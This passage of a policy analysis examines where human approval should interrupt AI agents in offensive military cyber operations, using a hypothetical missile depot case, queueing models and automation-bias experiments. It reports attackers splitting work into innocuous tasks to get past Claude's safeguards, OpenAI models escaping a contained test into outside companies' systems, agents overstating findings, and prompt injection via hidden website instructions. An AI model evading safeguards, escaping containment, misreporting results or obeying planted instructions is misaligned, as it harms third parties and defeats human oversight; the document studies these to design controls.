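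The proportionality test and the limit in the rules of engagement can give different answers because only proportionality weighs the harm against the military advantage. If the depot had already sent out all its missiles, stopping the scheduling server would achieve almost nothing, and even a small risk to the hospital might be excessive. If the shutdown would prevent an imminent attack on a city, the same risk might be lawful but still exceed the limit. The commander would then need permission from whoever set the limit.

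The tests may also count different kinds of harm. The ICRC lists deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects as the incidental harm that matters for proportionality, so the disagreement about when a loss of service counts as damage applies here too. When estimating collateral effects, the Joint Chiefs of Staff treat even temporary effects in cyberspace as damage. An estimate could therefore include 39 businesses that lost a day's work, and a lawyer might later leave most of them out when judging proportionality.

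Indirect harm belongs in both the collateral estimate and the commander's decision if planners should expect it. For instance, if an attack on satellite navigation would foreseeably cause traffic accidents, the commander couldn't ignore them merely because the attack wouldn't damage any vehicles directly.

### Proposed methods for cyber operations

None of the main public proposals has been tested nearly as thoroughly as estimates of a bomb's damage radius. The most developed is *Assessment Methodology for Collateral Damage and Military (Dis)Advantage in Cyber Operations*, from Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands (2018). It divides effects into military advantage, collateral damage and military disadvantage. The third category is useful because an operation can backfire on the force that launches it. Like the conventional method, it works in stages and includes measures to reduce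 unintended effects.

The Delft researchers reviewed doctrine, conducted two series of interviews with military commanders and did fieldwork in joint exercises. They then tried the method on one realistic case with a focus group of nine military experts, and discussed it with four more in person. These thirteen experts could judge whether the method was clear and covered the right factors, but establishing whether its predictions are accurate requires comparing them with the outcomes of a number of operations.

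Maathuis and colleagues (2020) continued this work with a computer model that estimates an operation's effects and also assesses proportionality. Combining the two in one tool is risky, though a commander might find the proportionality assessment convenient. The approver could take "proportionate" as a technical finding, when it depends on how much the commander values the military advantage.

A proposal from Canada's staff college would add a separate collateral effects estimate to the Canadian targeting cycle, while keeping the existing damage estimate and the commander's own assessment of effects. This separation is sensible, although the proposal has no official force.

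NATO CCDCOE developed the *Cyber Commanders' Handbook*, including its collateral effects process, through workshops and written contributions, with help from officers in national cyber commands. Agreement among experts supports the process, but less strongly than a record of correct predictions would.

An earlier method, published in 2012, used the example of Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Stuxnet also reached many thousands of other computers but did little to them, because it checked for a specific arrangement of industrial equipment before acting. The researchers concluded that planners could concentrate effects on a chosen target and greatly reduce collateral damage. By then, however, analysts had taken Stuxnet apart and knew how it behaved, whereas an approver has to judge a tool before anyone knows how it will behave on the target's network.

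According to a 2025 review of 74 papers on cyber collateral damage, research on offensive operations has concentrated on defence and intended effects, with less attention to unintended ones. Official work may be further ahead in secret, but public evidence of this is limited. The DoD Cyber Exchange, a Pentagon website, lists helping to develop a collateral effects estimation method for cyberspace among the tasks of the department's cyber workforce, but not as a core task for any job.

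### Whether the agent could make the estimate

An agent could probably produce a useful first draft of the collateral estimate. From inside the hosting firm's network, it might see which virtual machines share hardware and which services they rely on, and it could revise the estimate whenever its route changed. A human analyst working from a week-old target folder would struggle to keep the estimate current.

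However, the agent may be unable to see the most important facts. The firm's systems might identify the hospital only as a numbered account that uses a lot of storage. They would probably not show whether the hospital has paper records or whether the ambulance service relies on its computers. The agent could learn more by entering the hospital's own systems, but this would expose the hospital to some of the danger the estimate was meant to help avoid.

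Training could also favour low estimates of collateral effects, even if nobody intended this, if developers reward an agent for completing operations and approvers reject requests with high estimates. This is another reason to require evidence from outside the agent. A second agent might catch some errors, but it could easily make the same mistakes if it used the same model and data.

A force could adapt rules from the conventional method for cyber operations. Analysts must qualify on an accredited course and obtain local certification before they make operational estimates. Even when troops make a quick estimate in the field, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want a certified analyst in the approval chain. A technical group must also accredit software that calculates how much walls and terrain shield people from a blast. In a cyber operation, a certified analyst outside the unit that runs the agent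 could check the agent's estimate against an independent customer list, with the authority to send the request back.

Certification is of little use if nobody compares the estimates with actual outcomes. Critics already say this comparison is missing for bombing. Marc Garlasco, a former targeting official who now advises the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon had never reconciled predicted and actual civilian casualties in the more than 20 years Garlasco had worked on the subject. The Pentagon replied that it was generally impractical to isolate the effect of one estimation tool. Larry Lewis, who had studied civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, strongly disagreed and said such statistics were necessary because predictions and outcomes differed.

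Checking the estimates would be harder for cyber operations. The hosting firm might never announce an outage, and the agent might have left the network before the outage began. Bad estimates also take a long time to detect when failures are rare. If the agent estimated a 5% chance of stopping the shared machine and the true chance was 15%, a force could still run ten such operations without a failure about one time in five. Its commanders might conclude that the agent's estimates were reliable when the true risk was three times as high. Rehearsals on copies of real networks would provide more cases, but a copy contains only the dependencies that its builders knew about.

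## Where approval should fall between reconnaissance and effect

A warning that a hospital might lose its records is useful only if the agent stops while somebody can still act on the warning. The most detailed public account of where people stop a cyber agent is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes attacks by a group that Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored. In September 2025, the group was using agents based on Claude, Anthropic's own model, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a handful of them.

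### How the attackers used approval

Anthropic estimates that the agents did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and intervened at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per campaign, according to Anthropic's shorter summary. An operator began a campaign by entering a target, so the figure probably applies to each target. People would then have made at most 180 decisions across thirty targets, and probably far fewer, because most of the intrusions failed.

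The operators approved the move from reconnaissance to exploiting a weakness, the use of stolen credentials to reach further systems, and the final choice of which data to take and keep. Anthropic gives times for two typical sequences:

| Sequence | Agent's work | Operator's work | What the operator approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a weakness and getting in | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes | Exploiting the weakness |
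| Extracting a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes | Which data to take |

Anthropic could see only what happened in Claude, so these times may leave out checks that the operators made elsewhere. The operators had reason to check, because the agents often overstated their findings and sometimes reported credentials that didn't work. The security firm Irregular concludes in *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated* that this checking slowed the campaign.

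The approvals also came later than the list suggests. By the time an operator agreed to exploit a weakness, the agent had already written an exploit for it and confirmed that it worked on the live target. In the database sequence, the agent had logged in with stolen credentials, created a new account to keep its access, and downloaded the results before anyone reviewed them. MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack techniques, says the review came before the data left the victim's network, so "downloaded" may only mean that the agent had gathered the data in one place. Either way, the agent had read the data and changed the victim's system before the review.

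These approval points served the attackers' interests. An operator reviewing a request would have wanted to know whether the weakness was real and whether the data was worth having. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that anyone considered whether a victim's customers might lose a service. The campaign is good evidence that a few approval points can be enough to run an agent across many targets, but it doesn't provide any evidence that they protect anyone else.

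### Every action, every phase, or stated conditions

An armed force could require approval for every action the agent takes, for each phase of the operation, or whenever a stated condition is met.

*WiFiPenTester* (2026), a tool for testing the security of wireless networks, requires its user's approval before each call to the language model and each active transmission. Its designers chose this because radio is a shared medium, so a test of one network can disrupt a neighbour's devices. Approval for every action suits a tool that takes a few deliberate actions with its user sitting beside it. The agents in the 2025 campaign, however, made thousands of requests at their peak, often several per second. A person who spent ten seconds on each of 3,000 requests would need more than eight hours.

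Dotterrer and colleagues expect that a force will lose the operational benefit of autonomy if it verifies every action, and that errors will build up unnoticed if it verifies too rarely. They think the best points for human direction are still undefined.

An approver who reviews every action could also miss an intrusion, even with unlimited time. The 2025 attackers split their work into small tasks so that each would look like legitimate security testing to Claude. Irregular points out that the intrusion became visible only in the sequence of tasks. A human approver who saw the same tasks one at a time might have approved them all too.

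Approval by phase, which the attackers used, partly avoids this because the person gets fewer requests and sees what the agent has found so far. But an agent repeats its phases after every move, so it may be unclear whether permission to exploit the first machine also covers the fourth. Phase boundaries are also easy to stretch. In the 2025 campaign, testing a weakness on a live system counted as work before exploitation. A single phase can also contain very different risks, since "moving to further systems" could mean reaching the depot's print server or the hospital's patient records.

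Approval by condition relies on escalation triggers, which stop the agent in any phase when a specified sign of risk appears. Developers can build these triggers with hooks, which *Externalization in LLM Agents* describes as software checks that operators attach to particular events, such as tool calls. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* (Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani, 2026) includes explicit thresholds for human intervention among its four principles for defensive agents.

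*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), a civilian system for running scientific computing jobs, lets its agents read logs and documentation without asking, and edit files inside the user's own project directories. At the ordinary approval setting, they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory or submitting a job, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. The designers added the rule about other directories because an agent could otherwise alter the file that sets its own permissions, and a military agent needs the same protection.

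The drawback is that somebody has to think of the right conditions beforehand, and software has to detect them. A phase gate produces a request every time, whereas a badly written condition may never produce one. The agent's supervisors could then take the lack of requests as a sign that all is well.

### Four conditions for stopping

Four conditions would cover most of the steps that need a person's judgement. The agent should stop for human approval when it is about to touch a system that nobody has validated or cleared, switch from collecting information to causing an effect, do something the force cannot reverse, or expose more people to harm.

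An uncleared system is one that is on neither the list of validated targets nor the list of machines the agent may pass through. Companies face the same problem when they use agents for penetration testing, which means breaking into a client's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026) describes a common failure in which an agent follows a redirect to a machine outside the agreed scope. It proposes using a separate model to estimate the probability that each new system is in scope. In one example, a machine with an ambiguous name scores 0.55, and a person decides. The separate model always gives the same answer to the same question, which a language model may not, but it could still be consistently wrong, for example about a machine that is named after the depot but belongs to a civilian haulier.

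The agent must also be unable to grant its own request. In *From Capability to Assurance in Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses* (2026), the permission is a digitally signed grant that the agent's session can narrow but never widen. Events in summer 2026 showed why an instruction to stay in scope may not be enough. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* describes how OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of uninvolved companies while pursuing a narrow test task. OpenAI had built a technical barrier to contain the models, so even an enforced gate can fail against a capable agent.

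The change from collecting to causing effects could come when the agent first alters someone else's system or when it first denies someone the use of it. When the 2025 agent created an account, it altered the victim's system but stopped nothing from working. Almost every entry would trigger a gate at the first alteration, and the check for uncleared systems already applies there. This gate makes more sense before the first denial, enforced by withholding the tools that cause one.

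An approval point between reconnaissance and effect may soon matter outside the armed forces. A presidential memorandum from summer 2026 sets up a programme for authorised companies to conduct surveillance and effects operations against foreign cybercriminal groups, under government control. It prohibits operations likely to kill or seriously injure people or to amount to a use of force. Just Security found nothing in it that excludes AI agents. Because the prohibitions concern an operation's consequences, they would rarely restrict an agent that only watches. Letting the same agent then disrupt a group's servers would need separate approval.

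To deal with irreversible effects, *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) proposes letting a defensive agent cut off a live session by itself but requiring explicit human authorisation before it wipes data. The agent must also prepare a way to undo each action and rehearse containment measures on a copy of the network. These safeguards are harder to apply in an attack, because the attacking force usually has neither the enemy's backups nor a complete copy of the enemy's network. Sorting actions by type can also mislead. Cutting off a session is a nuisance for an office worker but may do lasting harm if a surgeon is using it to view a scan.

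Whether an action needs approval should probably depend more on how quickly it becomes irreversible than on what type of action it is. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score human control partly by the time between when the people in charge can observe an action and when it becomes irreversible. This suggests requiring prior approval for actions that become irreversible before a supervisor can notice a mistake and cut off the agent. If that takes five minutes, a deletion that takes 20 seconds needs approval beforehand, while a process that becomes irreversible only after six hours may just need somebody to watch it.

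The circle of people widens when the agent exposes anyone the last approver did not take into account. If the agent moves from one customer's rented virtual machine to storage that all 40 customers use, it exposes 39 more customers, even if it only reads a settings file. The agent may not know who these people are, so the rule should treat access to shared equipment as exposing everyone who depends on it. The rule should also count everyone exposed since the last approval, because an agent that must ask only before exposing more than five new customers in a single step could add three at each of ten steps and expose 30 without asking.

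### Each step of the loop

Each step of the agent's loop needs different checks from the targeting cycle, and only some of those checks require the agent to wait.

| Step | Checks that apply | Should the agent wait for a person? |
|---|---|---|
| Survey from outside | Authority to collect; protected and excluded systems | Only near fragile or especially sensitive systems |
| Test a weakness and enter | Permission to enter; intelligence gain and loss; collateral effects | Yes, at least once for each owner's network |
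| Look around inside | Limits set in the entry approval | Usually not |
| Move to another system | Validation or clearance; collateral effects | If the system is uncleared or more people are exposed |
| Copy data | Authority to collect; limits on protected data | If the data falls outside the approved categories |
| Cause an effect | Current validation; positive identification; legal advice; collateral effects; proportionality where it applies | Yes |
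| Stop or restore | Assessment of the result | No |

The case for allowing reconnaissance without approval is strong. Most of it changes nothing, and strangers probe machines on the public internet all the time. Reconnaissance also supplies the evidence for later approvals, so requiring approval at the very start would make the approver decide when they know least. In the 2025 campaign, agents catalogued hundreds of services without human guidance. An approver reviewing each query would have learned almost nothing from the first few hundred requests.

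However, probing can break things. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) warns that running an ordinary network scanner in a power plant could have catastrophic results because the equipment is fragile. The agent may not know that a system is fragile until it has probed it, so it should start with existing records and traffic it can observe passively, and ask for approval before it actively probes anything that might be industrial or medical equipment.

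Probing can also give the operation away. If the depot's administrators notice it, they may close the route and look for others. The agent can also be attacked through what it reads. Happe and colleagues describe how a website could contain hidden instructions telling any agent that scans it to attack another site. The approver couldn't see those instructions before the scan either, so a gate there would do little, but one before the agent touches an uncleared system could stop the resulting attack.

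Defenders who detect an intruder often can't tell whether it came to spy or to prepare an attack. The Just Security article *When AI Runs the Operations* warns that an operation mistaken for an attack on nuclear command systems could cause a crisis between nuclear powers. It recommends that states commit not to deploy highly autonomous agents against these systems. That seems right, since an approval point is of little use where even one misread probe is too dangerous. For other high-risk offensive operations, the article recommends executive-level authorisation with a documented risk assessment.

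Access gained for spying can later be used for attack. In the 2025 campaign, Anthropic found signs that the attackers passed their access to other teams once they had collected the intelligence they wanted. In a military operation, an officer who approved entry for spying might never learn that another unit now planned to use the same access for sabotage. This is a good reason to require fresh approval when access changes hands, but a weaker reason to restrict surveys from outside, which give nobody access.

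Testing a weakness on a live system should require approval, even though the 2025 attackers let their agent do it without any. Their approach had the advantage that the operator could approve a method the agent had already shown to work. But the test uses the weakness on the real machine, and could crash it before the approver gets the request. Testing a stolen password has a similar problem, because the agent has to enter the system to find out whether the password works. If the force knows enough about the target to build a copy, testing on that copy would give the approver some evidence without these risks.

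Once a person has approved entry, there are good arguments against requiring another approval at every machine. An agent waiting inside a network may lose its access or be discovered, and most machines along the way are unremarkable. One approval for each owner's network, with limits on how far the agent may go, would normally be enough, and the agent can then look around within those limits without further approval. An exception is information that could do harm merely by leaving its owner's control, such as patient records. Copying can't be undone, so the approved categories of data need to be clear before the agent starts.

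It is harder to decide whether the agent should need approval to add a tool or account that keeps its access open. The tool or account may remain after the operation, and another intruder might find and use it. That is a reason to require approval, which the 2025 campaign did not do at this point. However, the agent may need lasting access to restart the depot's server after 12 hours, so refusing it could make the shutdown harder to reverse. Whoever approves the entry could allow the tool or account on the condition that the agent removes it by a set date.

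A gate is easiest to justify immediately before the effect, when the force has the best evidence it will have before acting and nothing has yet stopped working. The main argument against placing it there is that contact with the agent may be impossible by then. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, note that Stuxnet could not communicate with its operators once it was inside the Iranian plant, whose network had no connection to the internet. If an agent will lose contact, the last gate has to come before that happens, and the person approving has to accept older evidence.

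The agent should never need approval to stop an effect. If an effect were spreading to a hospital, waiting for approval to end it would cause harm.

### What counts as an autonomous cyber weapon

The position of the gates can also determine whether an agent counts as an autonomous weapon. Nayak and colleagues define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that, within a state's authorisation, selects its own targets from a set and chooses its own actions "without real-time human approval of the individual engagement". If a person authorises each action against each target, the system falls outside the definition. They exclude the SolarWinds espionage campaign and the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid because investigators found human operators behind the actions.

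By this definition, the same software could become a weapon when someone changes a setting. The meaning of "engagement" in a network is also unclear. The operators in the 2025 campaign approved exploitation, but not every action on every machine. They therefore approved the engagements if an engagement is an intrusion into a company, but mostly didn't if it is each action against a machine inside the company. An agent that must stop for approval under stated conditions would be similarly hard to classify.

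Buchan and Tsagourias place cyber weapons on a continuum of autonomy. A weapon has limited autonomy if it follows predetermined scenarios or if people authorise or supervise it. It is highly autonomous if it adapts to complex surroundings and has no contact with people after launch. They give Stuxnet as an example of high autonomy. But Wettstein's *Policy and Technical Recommendations for Integrating Autonomy into Military Offensive Cyberspace Operations* (2025) uses Stuxnet and another worm, Conficker, as evidence that cyber operations had reached only low to medium autonomy. A rule that required approval for "highly autonomous" weapons would therefore be hard to apply.

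Lawyers also disagree about the relationship between commander and agent. Buchan and Tsagourias compare the agent to a soldier, because both act within a system of command even when they make their own choices. Haataja, in *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, a paper for the Australian Army, thinks such systems are best understood as tools. The comparison with soldiers could encourage commanders to give an agent more discretion as it gains experience, which would be unwise after a change of model. On either view, a person remains responsible for deciding how much the agent may do alone.

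### Who wants a gate where

Nayak and colleagues would require a panel that includes independent experts to conduct a legal review of any system that acts without human approval for each engagement. If the system's possible targets included civilian ones, they would also require a legislature's consent. They draw on work by Roff and Moyes, who treat deliberate human judgement over each engagement as the test of control. They also cite Ekelhof, who found that control in military operations is spread across the targeting cycle rather than concentrated at the point of firing. Ekelhof's finding fits cyber operations better than Roff and Moyes's test does, because by the time an agent is ready to shut down a server, it may already have disrupted the firm that hosts it.

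Nayak and colleagues scored 11 past operations, including NotPetya and the Viasat attack, and none came close to their threshold for meaningful human control. But they chose the weights and threshold themselves and describe them as illustrative, so the scores are better evidence of how strict their standard is than of how many approval points an operation needs.

Happe and colleagues want people to stay in the loop whenever an agent runs outside a contained test environment. They regard this as protection against accidents but not malice, since a malicious operator can approve the attack. The 2025 campaign is a good example. For an armed force, this limit means the approver must have some duty to the people at risk, and preferably shouldn't be judged only by how many operations succeed.

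Others would reserve the gate for irreversible acts, as *SENTINEL-RL* does for defence. This rule is attractive because it produces few requests and concentrates on the worst mistakes, but in the depot case the agent might complete the whole operation without asking anybody. It could reasonably classify entry to the hosting firm as reversible, because it can leave, and the shutdown as reversible, because it can restart the server.

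An opinion article in The Cipher Brief in May 2026 calls for rules that separate reversible from irreversible actions, contained from uncontained effects, and narrow from broad consequences. It objects that a blanket human-in-the-loop policy ignores these distinctions. In the depot case, asking whether the effects are contained and how many people they could reach would catch the risk to the firm's other customers, which a test of reversibility alone could miss. The article also argues that cyber operations leave more room for autonomy than lethal strikes because they don't endanger lives on the same scale. That is probably true of most cyber operations, but it shouldn't be assumed of one that passes through a hospital's supplier.

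In a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Wettstein sees a "significant opportunity" for more autonomy in offensive operations. Wettstein argues that forces have found weapons harder to adopt the more autonomous and lethal they are, and that cyber operations have so far been neither very autonomous nor very lethal. The 2025 campaign has since weakened the claim that cyber operations involve little autonomy. Wettstein also built three interfaces for agents in a simulated network, with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. The interfaces show that one system can support different levels of control, but they do not establish which level a commander should choose.

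US Army officials have discussed letting that choice depend on circumstances, under a possible "risk continuum" policy. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, described the idea in terms of risk appetite, according to Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go*. Human oversight might remain the default in peacetime, while a wave of attacks in wartime might justify a lower threshold for letting agents act. The idea concerns defending the Army's own networks, where delay can let an intruder spread and a mistake would damage the Army's own machines. Those reasons for a lower threshold don't apply to an attack through the hosting firm.

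### The gates in the depot case

Suppose the order allows the agent to survey the depot and the hosting firm from outside. The agent finds a possible weakness in the firm's systems and stops before testing it, because nobody has cleared these machines and the test could affect 40 customers the original order didn't cover. It sends a request for approval to someone with authority over action in third-party networks. The request includes an independent customer list, the estimate of collateral effects, and an assessment of any intelligence the operation might put at risk. Waiting carries fairly little risk at this point. The firm may repair the weakness, but its engineers can't discover the agent in their systems because it hasn't entered them yet.

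The approver lets the agent use one virtual machine that the depot rents, and forbids it to open other customers' data. Once inside, the agent finds that it can proceed only through the firm's shared storage. It stops again for approval, because a fault there could affect the hospital. The approver might refuse, ask whether the hospital has a separate backup, or wait until the storage is less busy.

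The order names the depot's network, so the agent can enter it without another approval. When the agent finds the second server, it may record what it can see without entering it. The staff then refer that server to the target board and have to work out whether it is a backup for the scheduling server. The agent can keep preparing in the meantime, but it has no means of stopping either machine.

The last gate controls the release of the shutdown tool. The commander, or someone with delegated authority, confirms that the scheduling server is still a valid target, that the agent has identified it correctly, and that the estimate of harm still covers the route. They should also ask how the agent will restart the server. If they approve, the agent receives a tool that works only on that server and for a short time. After 12 hours, the agent restores the server without needing further approval.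 If the depot's staff have already restarted it, the agent leaves it running, because the approval covered one shutdown.

If everything goes to plan, the agent stops twice for approval, before testing the firm's weakness and before receiving the shutdown tool. The shared storage and the second server each add a decision, for a total of four, about as many as the 2025 attackers made per campaign. Unlike theirs, the first request here comes before the agent has tried anything on the firm's machines. The final wait is the most dangerous for the operation because the agent is inside an enemy network, where the depot's administrators may find it. The staff can shorten that wait by preparing the request while the agent is still on its way, so that the commander mainly has to check what has changed.

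## Whether human approval keeps its value at machine speed

The depot operation needs about four human decisions, and a common objection is that people are too slow to make them. This objection combines three claims: that the operation may be unable to wait for an answer, that staff may receive more requests than they can review, and that the approver may not have time to understand the case.

Each claim needs its own evidence. How long an operation can wait depends on how soon the opportunity disappears. A force has to count requests and time reviews to find out whether its staff can cope, and measure how often approvers catch mistakes to find out whether they understand their cases. The remedies differ too. A second officer on shift would shorten a backlog but wouldn't help an approver who can't check what the agent reports about the hosting firm.

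### Operations that cannot wait

The claim that there is no time to ask for human approval is most convincing in defence. If an intruder is wiping a headquarters' servers one after another, each minute spent waiting for approval may mean losing another server. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day exercise at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026, in which 14 senior executives from technology companies and Army leaders talked through an invented crisis in the Indo-Pacific. In the scenario, an adversary used AI to attack Army networks continuously, and its attacks adapted faster than human defenders could respond. The organisers wrote that speed into the scenario, so the exercise is evidence of what worries the Army but not of how fast real attacks are.

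Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* reports that participants in the exercise discussed which processes the Army could eventually automate fully. Officials said the exercise concerned the defence of Army networks, not the use of AI in attacks. Lieutenant General Eubank of Army Cyber Command distinguished there between human speed, machine speed and organisational speed. Staff may spend three hours finding the right colonel to approve an action, and the colonel may then need only five minutes to consider it. A duty roster would remove most of that delay without reducing the colonel's time to consider the request.

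The Cipher Brief's opinion article also relies on defensive examples. It cites the Zero Day Clock, an industry tracker of the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first observed use in an attack. The tracker's average fell to a year around 2021, a month in 2025, and a week and then a day in 2026. These figures are a good reason to patch one's own machines quickly, perhaps without a person reviewing every patch, but they are much less relevant to how long a commander may take to decide whether to shut down an enemy server.

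A force planning an attack usually has more time, because it chooses when to start. The attackers who cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine in December 2015 had been inside the power companies' networks for months. A day-long review would have made little difference to their schedule.

Agents are shortening this preparation. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the institute's hardest cyber range in all 12 runs without human help. The range is a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the median run as 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, and the fastest as 5 hours 18 minutes. The earlier GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours. In April 2026, the best model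 the institute had tested completed only three of ten attempts at a much easier range, which the institute estimated would take people about 20 hours.

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the simulation also had no security team watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The missing security team matters most for approvals, because the results can't show how long an agent could wait for an answer inside a defended network before somebody found it.

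Still, the runs take hours, so four one-hour approvals would lengthen the median run from 15.4 hours to 19.4, which would normally be acceptable in a planned operation. Eubank's claim of six months' analytic work in two days suggests a bigger change, although Ceder doesn't specify what the work was or how anyone checked it. Two days of approvals would add about 1% to a six-month job but double the length of a two-day one.

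When an agent works faster, approval takes up a larger share of the operation, but the deadline stays the same. If a commander needs a depot's server down by Friday and the agent is ready on Tuesday instead of Thursday, the staff gain two days for review. A faster agent makes approval harder only if the opportunity also disappears faster, for example because the enemy uses its own agents to find intruders and repair weaknesses. The shorter opportunity would mostly affect requests the agent makes from inside a network.

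Burak Oktenli, in an opinion article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that if a system finishes an action before anyone can intervene, then in practice it acted without authority. Oktenli would make the system pause for a limited time before any high-stakes action and abort if no approval arrives. This is a sensible default for the depot, where the force would lose an opportunity but could try again, and less sensible for a defender whose servers are disappearing, because the intruder will carry on during the pause.

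### How many operations one reviewer can handle

Suppose an agent works for *T* minutes between gates, then waits *R* minutes while a person reviews its request. Each cycle takes *T* + *R* minutes, and the reviewer is busy for *R* of them. One reviewer can therefore serve at most (*T* + *R*)/*R* operations at once, and each operation runs at *T*/(*T* + *R*) of its speed without gates.

| Agent's work between gates (*T*) | Review (*R*) | Most operations per reviewer | Share of full speed |
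|---|---|---|---|
| 150 minutes | 6 minutes | 26 | 96% |
| 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 3.5 | 71% |
| 15 minutes | 60 minutes | 1.25 | 20% |
| 1 second | 30 seconds | About 1 | 3% |

The first row uses the midpoints of the time ranges Anthropic gave for finding a weakness and getting in during the 2025 campaign. In the second row, the agent works ten times faster. The third row keeps the faster agent but gives the approver an hour, perhaps enough to consult a lawyer and look through the hosting firm's customer list. In the last row, a human approves every action.

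The Cipher Brief argues that as long as a person performs the "decide" step, the whole cycle runs at human speed. That is nearly true when the person approves every one-second action, but wrong when the agent works for two and a half hours between questions, because the review then takes up only 4% of the cycle.

An agent slowed by human review to 20% of its unsupervised speed may still be fast enough, since it could be many times faster than a human team. But review reduces the gain from using a faster agent. With hour-long reviews, cutting the agent's work from 150 minutes to 15 shortens the cycle from 210 minutes to 75, so an agent that works ten times faster completes the operation less than three times faster.

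The limit of 26 operations also assumes that every review takes exactly six minutes and that each request arrives just as the reviewer finishes the one before. In practice, three agents may request approval within a minute of each other, or one difficult case may take half an hour. Requests then have to wait, even if the reviewer has enough time for them on average, because idle minutes from earlier in the shift can't be used later. The busier the reviewer is, the fewer gaps there are for catching up.

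A standard queueing model gives a rough estimate of the delay. In this model, the agent's work still averages 150 minutes and the review six, but both times vary at random (following exponential distributions), and the reviewer takes requests in the order they arrive.

| Operations | Reviewer's time in use | Average stop at each gate, including the review | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
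| 1 | 4% | 6 minutes | 96% |
| 13 | 49% | 10 minutes | 93% |
| 20 | 72% | 17 minutes | 90% |
| 26 | 88% | 28 minutes | 84% |
| 39 | Almost 100% | 85 minutes | 64% |

With 26 operations, an agent stops for an average of 28 minutes, of which the review takes six. Nobody is looking at its case for the other 22 minutes, and if the agent has stopped inside the depot's network, it risks discovery during that time for no benefit. A reviewer who can see several agents waiting will also be tempted to spend one minute on each case instead of six, so understaffing can lead reviewers to decide cases they don't properly understand.

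If two reviewers shared the queue for 26 operations, the average wait before a review would fall from about 22 minutes to less than two, because a request would wait only when both were busy. Each reviewer would be idle about half the time. A headquarters under pressure may see this as waste and assign them more operations, which would make the waits longer again.

The low cost of agents may strain the staff more than their speed does. At $168 a run, the computing for 100 runs like those on the institute's range would cost $16,800. Real operations would cost much more because they also need intelligence and infrastructure, but the cost of computing would no longer do much to limit their number. With four approvals each, 100 operations would produce 400 requests. One person would need a 40-hour week to handle them at six minutes each, or ten such weeks at an hour each.

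### Experiments on hurried decisions

Even with no queue, an approver may approve a mistake because a machine recommended it. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave about 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was correct.

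Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the advice came from an AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a moderate amount, and 16% for those with the most. Giving approvers a short introduction to AI might therefore make them trust it too much, though the differences between the groups are modest.

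The advice was often right, so changing an answer wasn't always a mistake. Participants got only about half of the practice rounds right, so many of them had good reason to doubt themselves. They changed their answers slightly more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds differed in both the time limit and how much of the aircraft was hidden, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of time pressure.

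Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the same experiment with 236 West Point cadets and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Cadets followed wrong advice from the AI in 3.9% of the easier rounds that the researchers analysed, and civilians did so in 9.0%. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

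Both groups also reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would suggest strong distrust, but the figure is probably too high. Kahn and colleagues describe these as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant. However, they count 516 such rounds for the cadets, and the design would produce only about 524 easier rounds with any AI advice, whether or not it contradicted the participant. If they counted all of those, the 45% includes people who kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

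The cadets' result is encouraging, but it may partly reflect skill as well as military training. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the civilians, although the statistical model adjusts for this. Labels influenced the cadets too. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when testing was described as still under way, even though the label was unrelated to whether the advice was correct. Describing the agent as "extensively tested" in an approval request might have a similar effect.

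The participants in these experiments committed to an answer before they saw the recommendation, and could reject the recommendation by doing nothing. An approver usually sees the agent's conclusion first and has no earlier answer to defend, which probably makes automation bias worse. The experiments also didn't test errors of omission, in which a person misses something because the system raised no alarm. In the depot case, an approver could make this error if the agent never mentioned the hospital.

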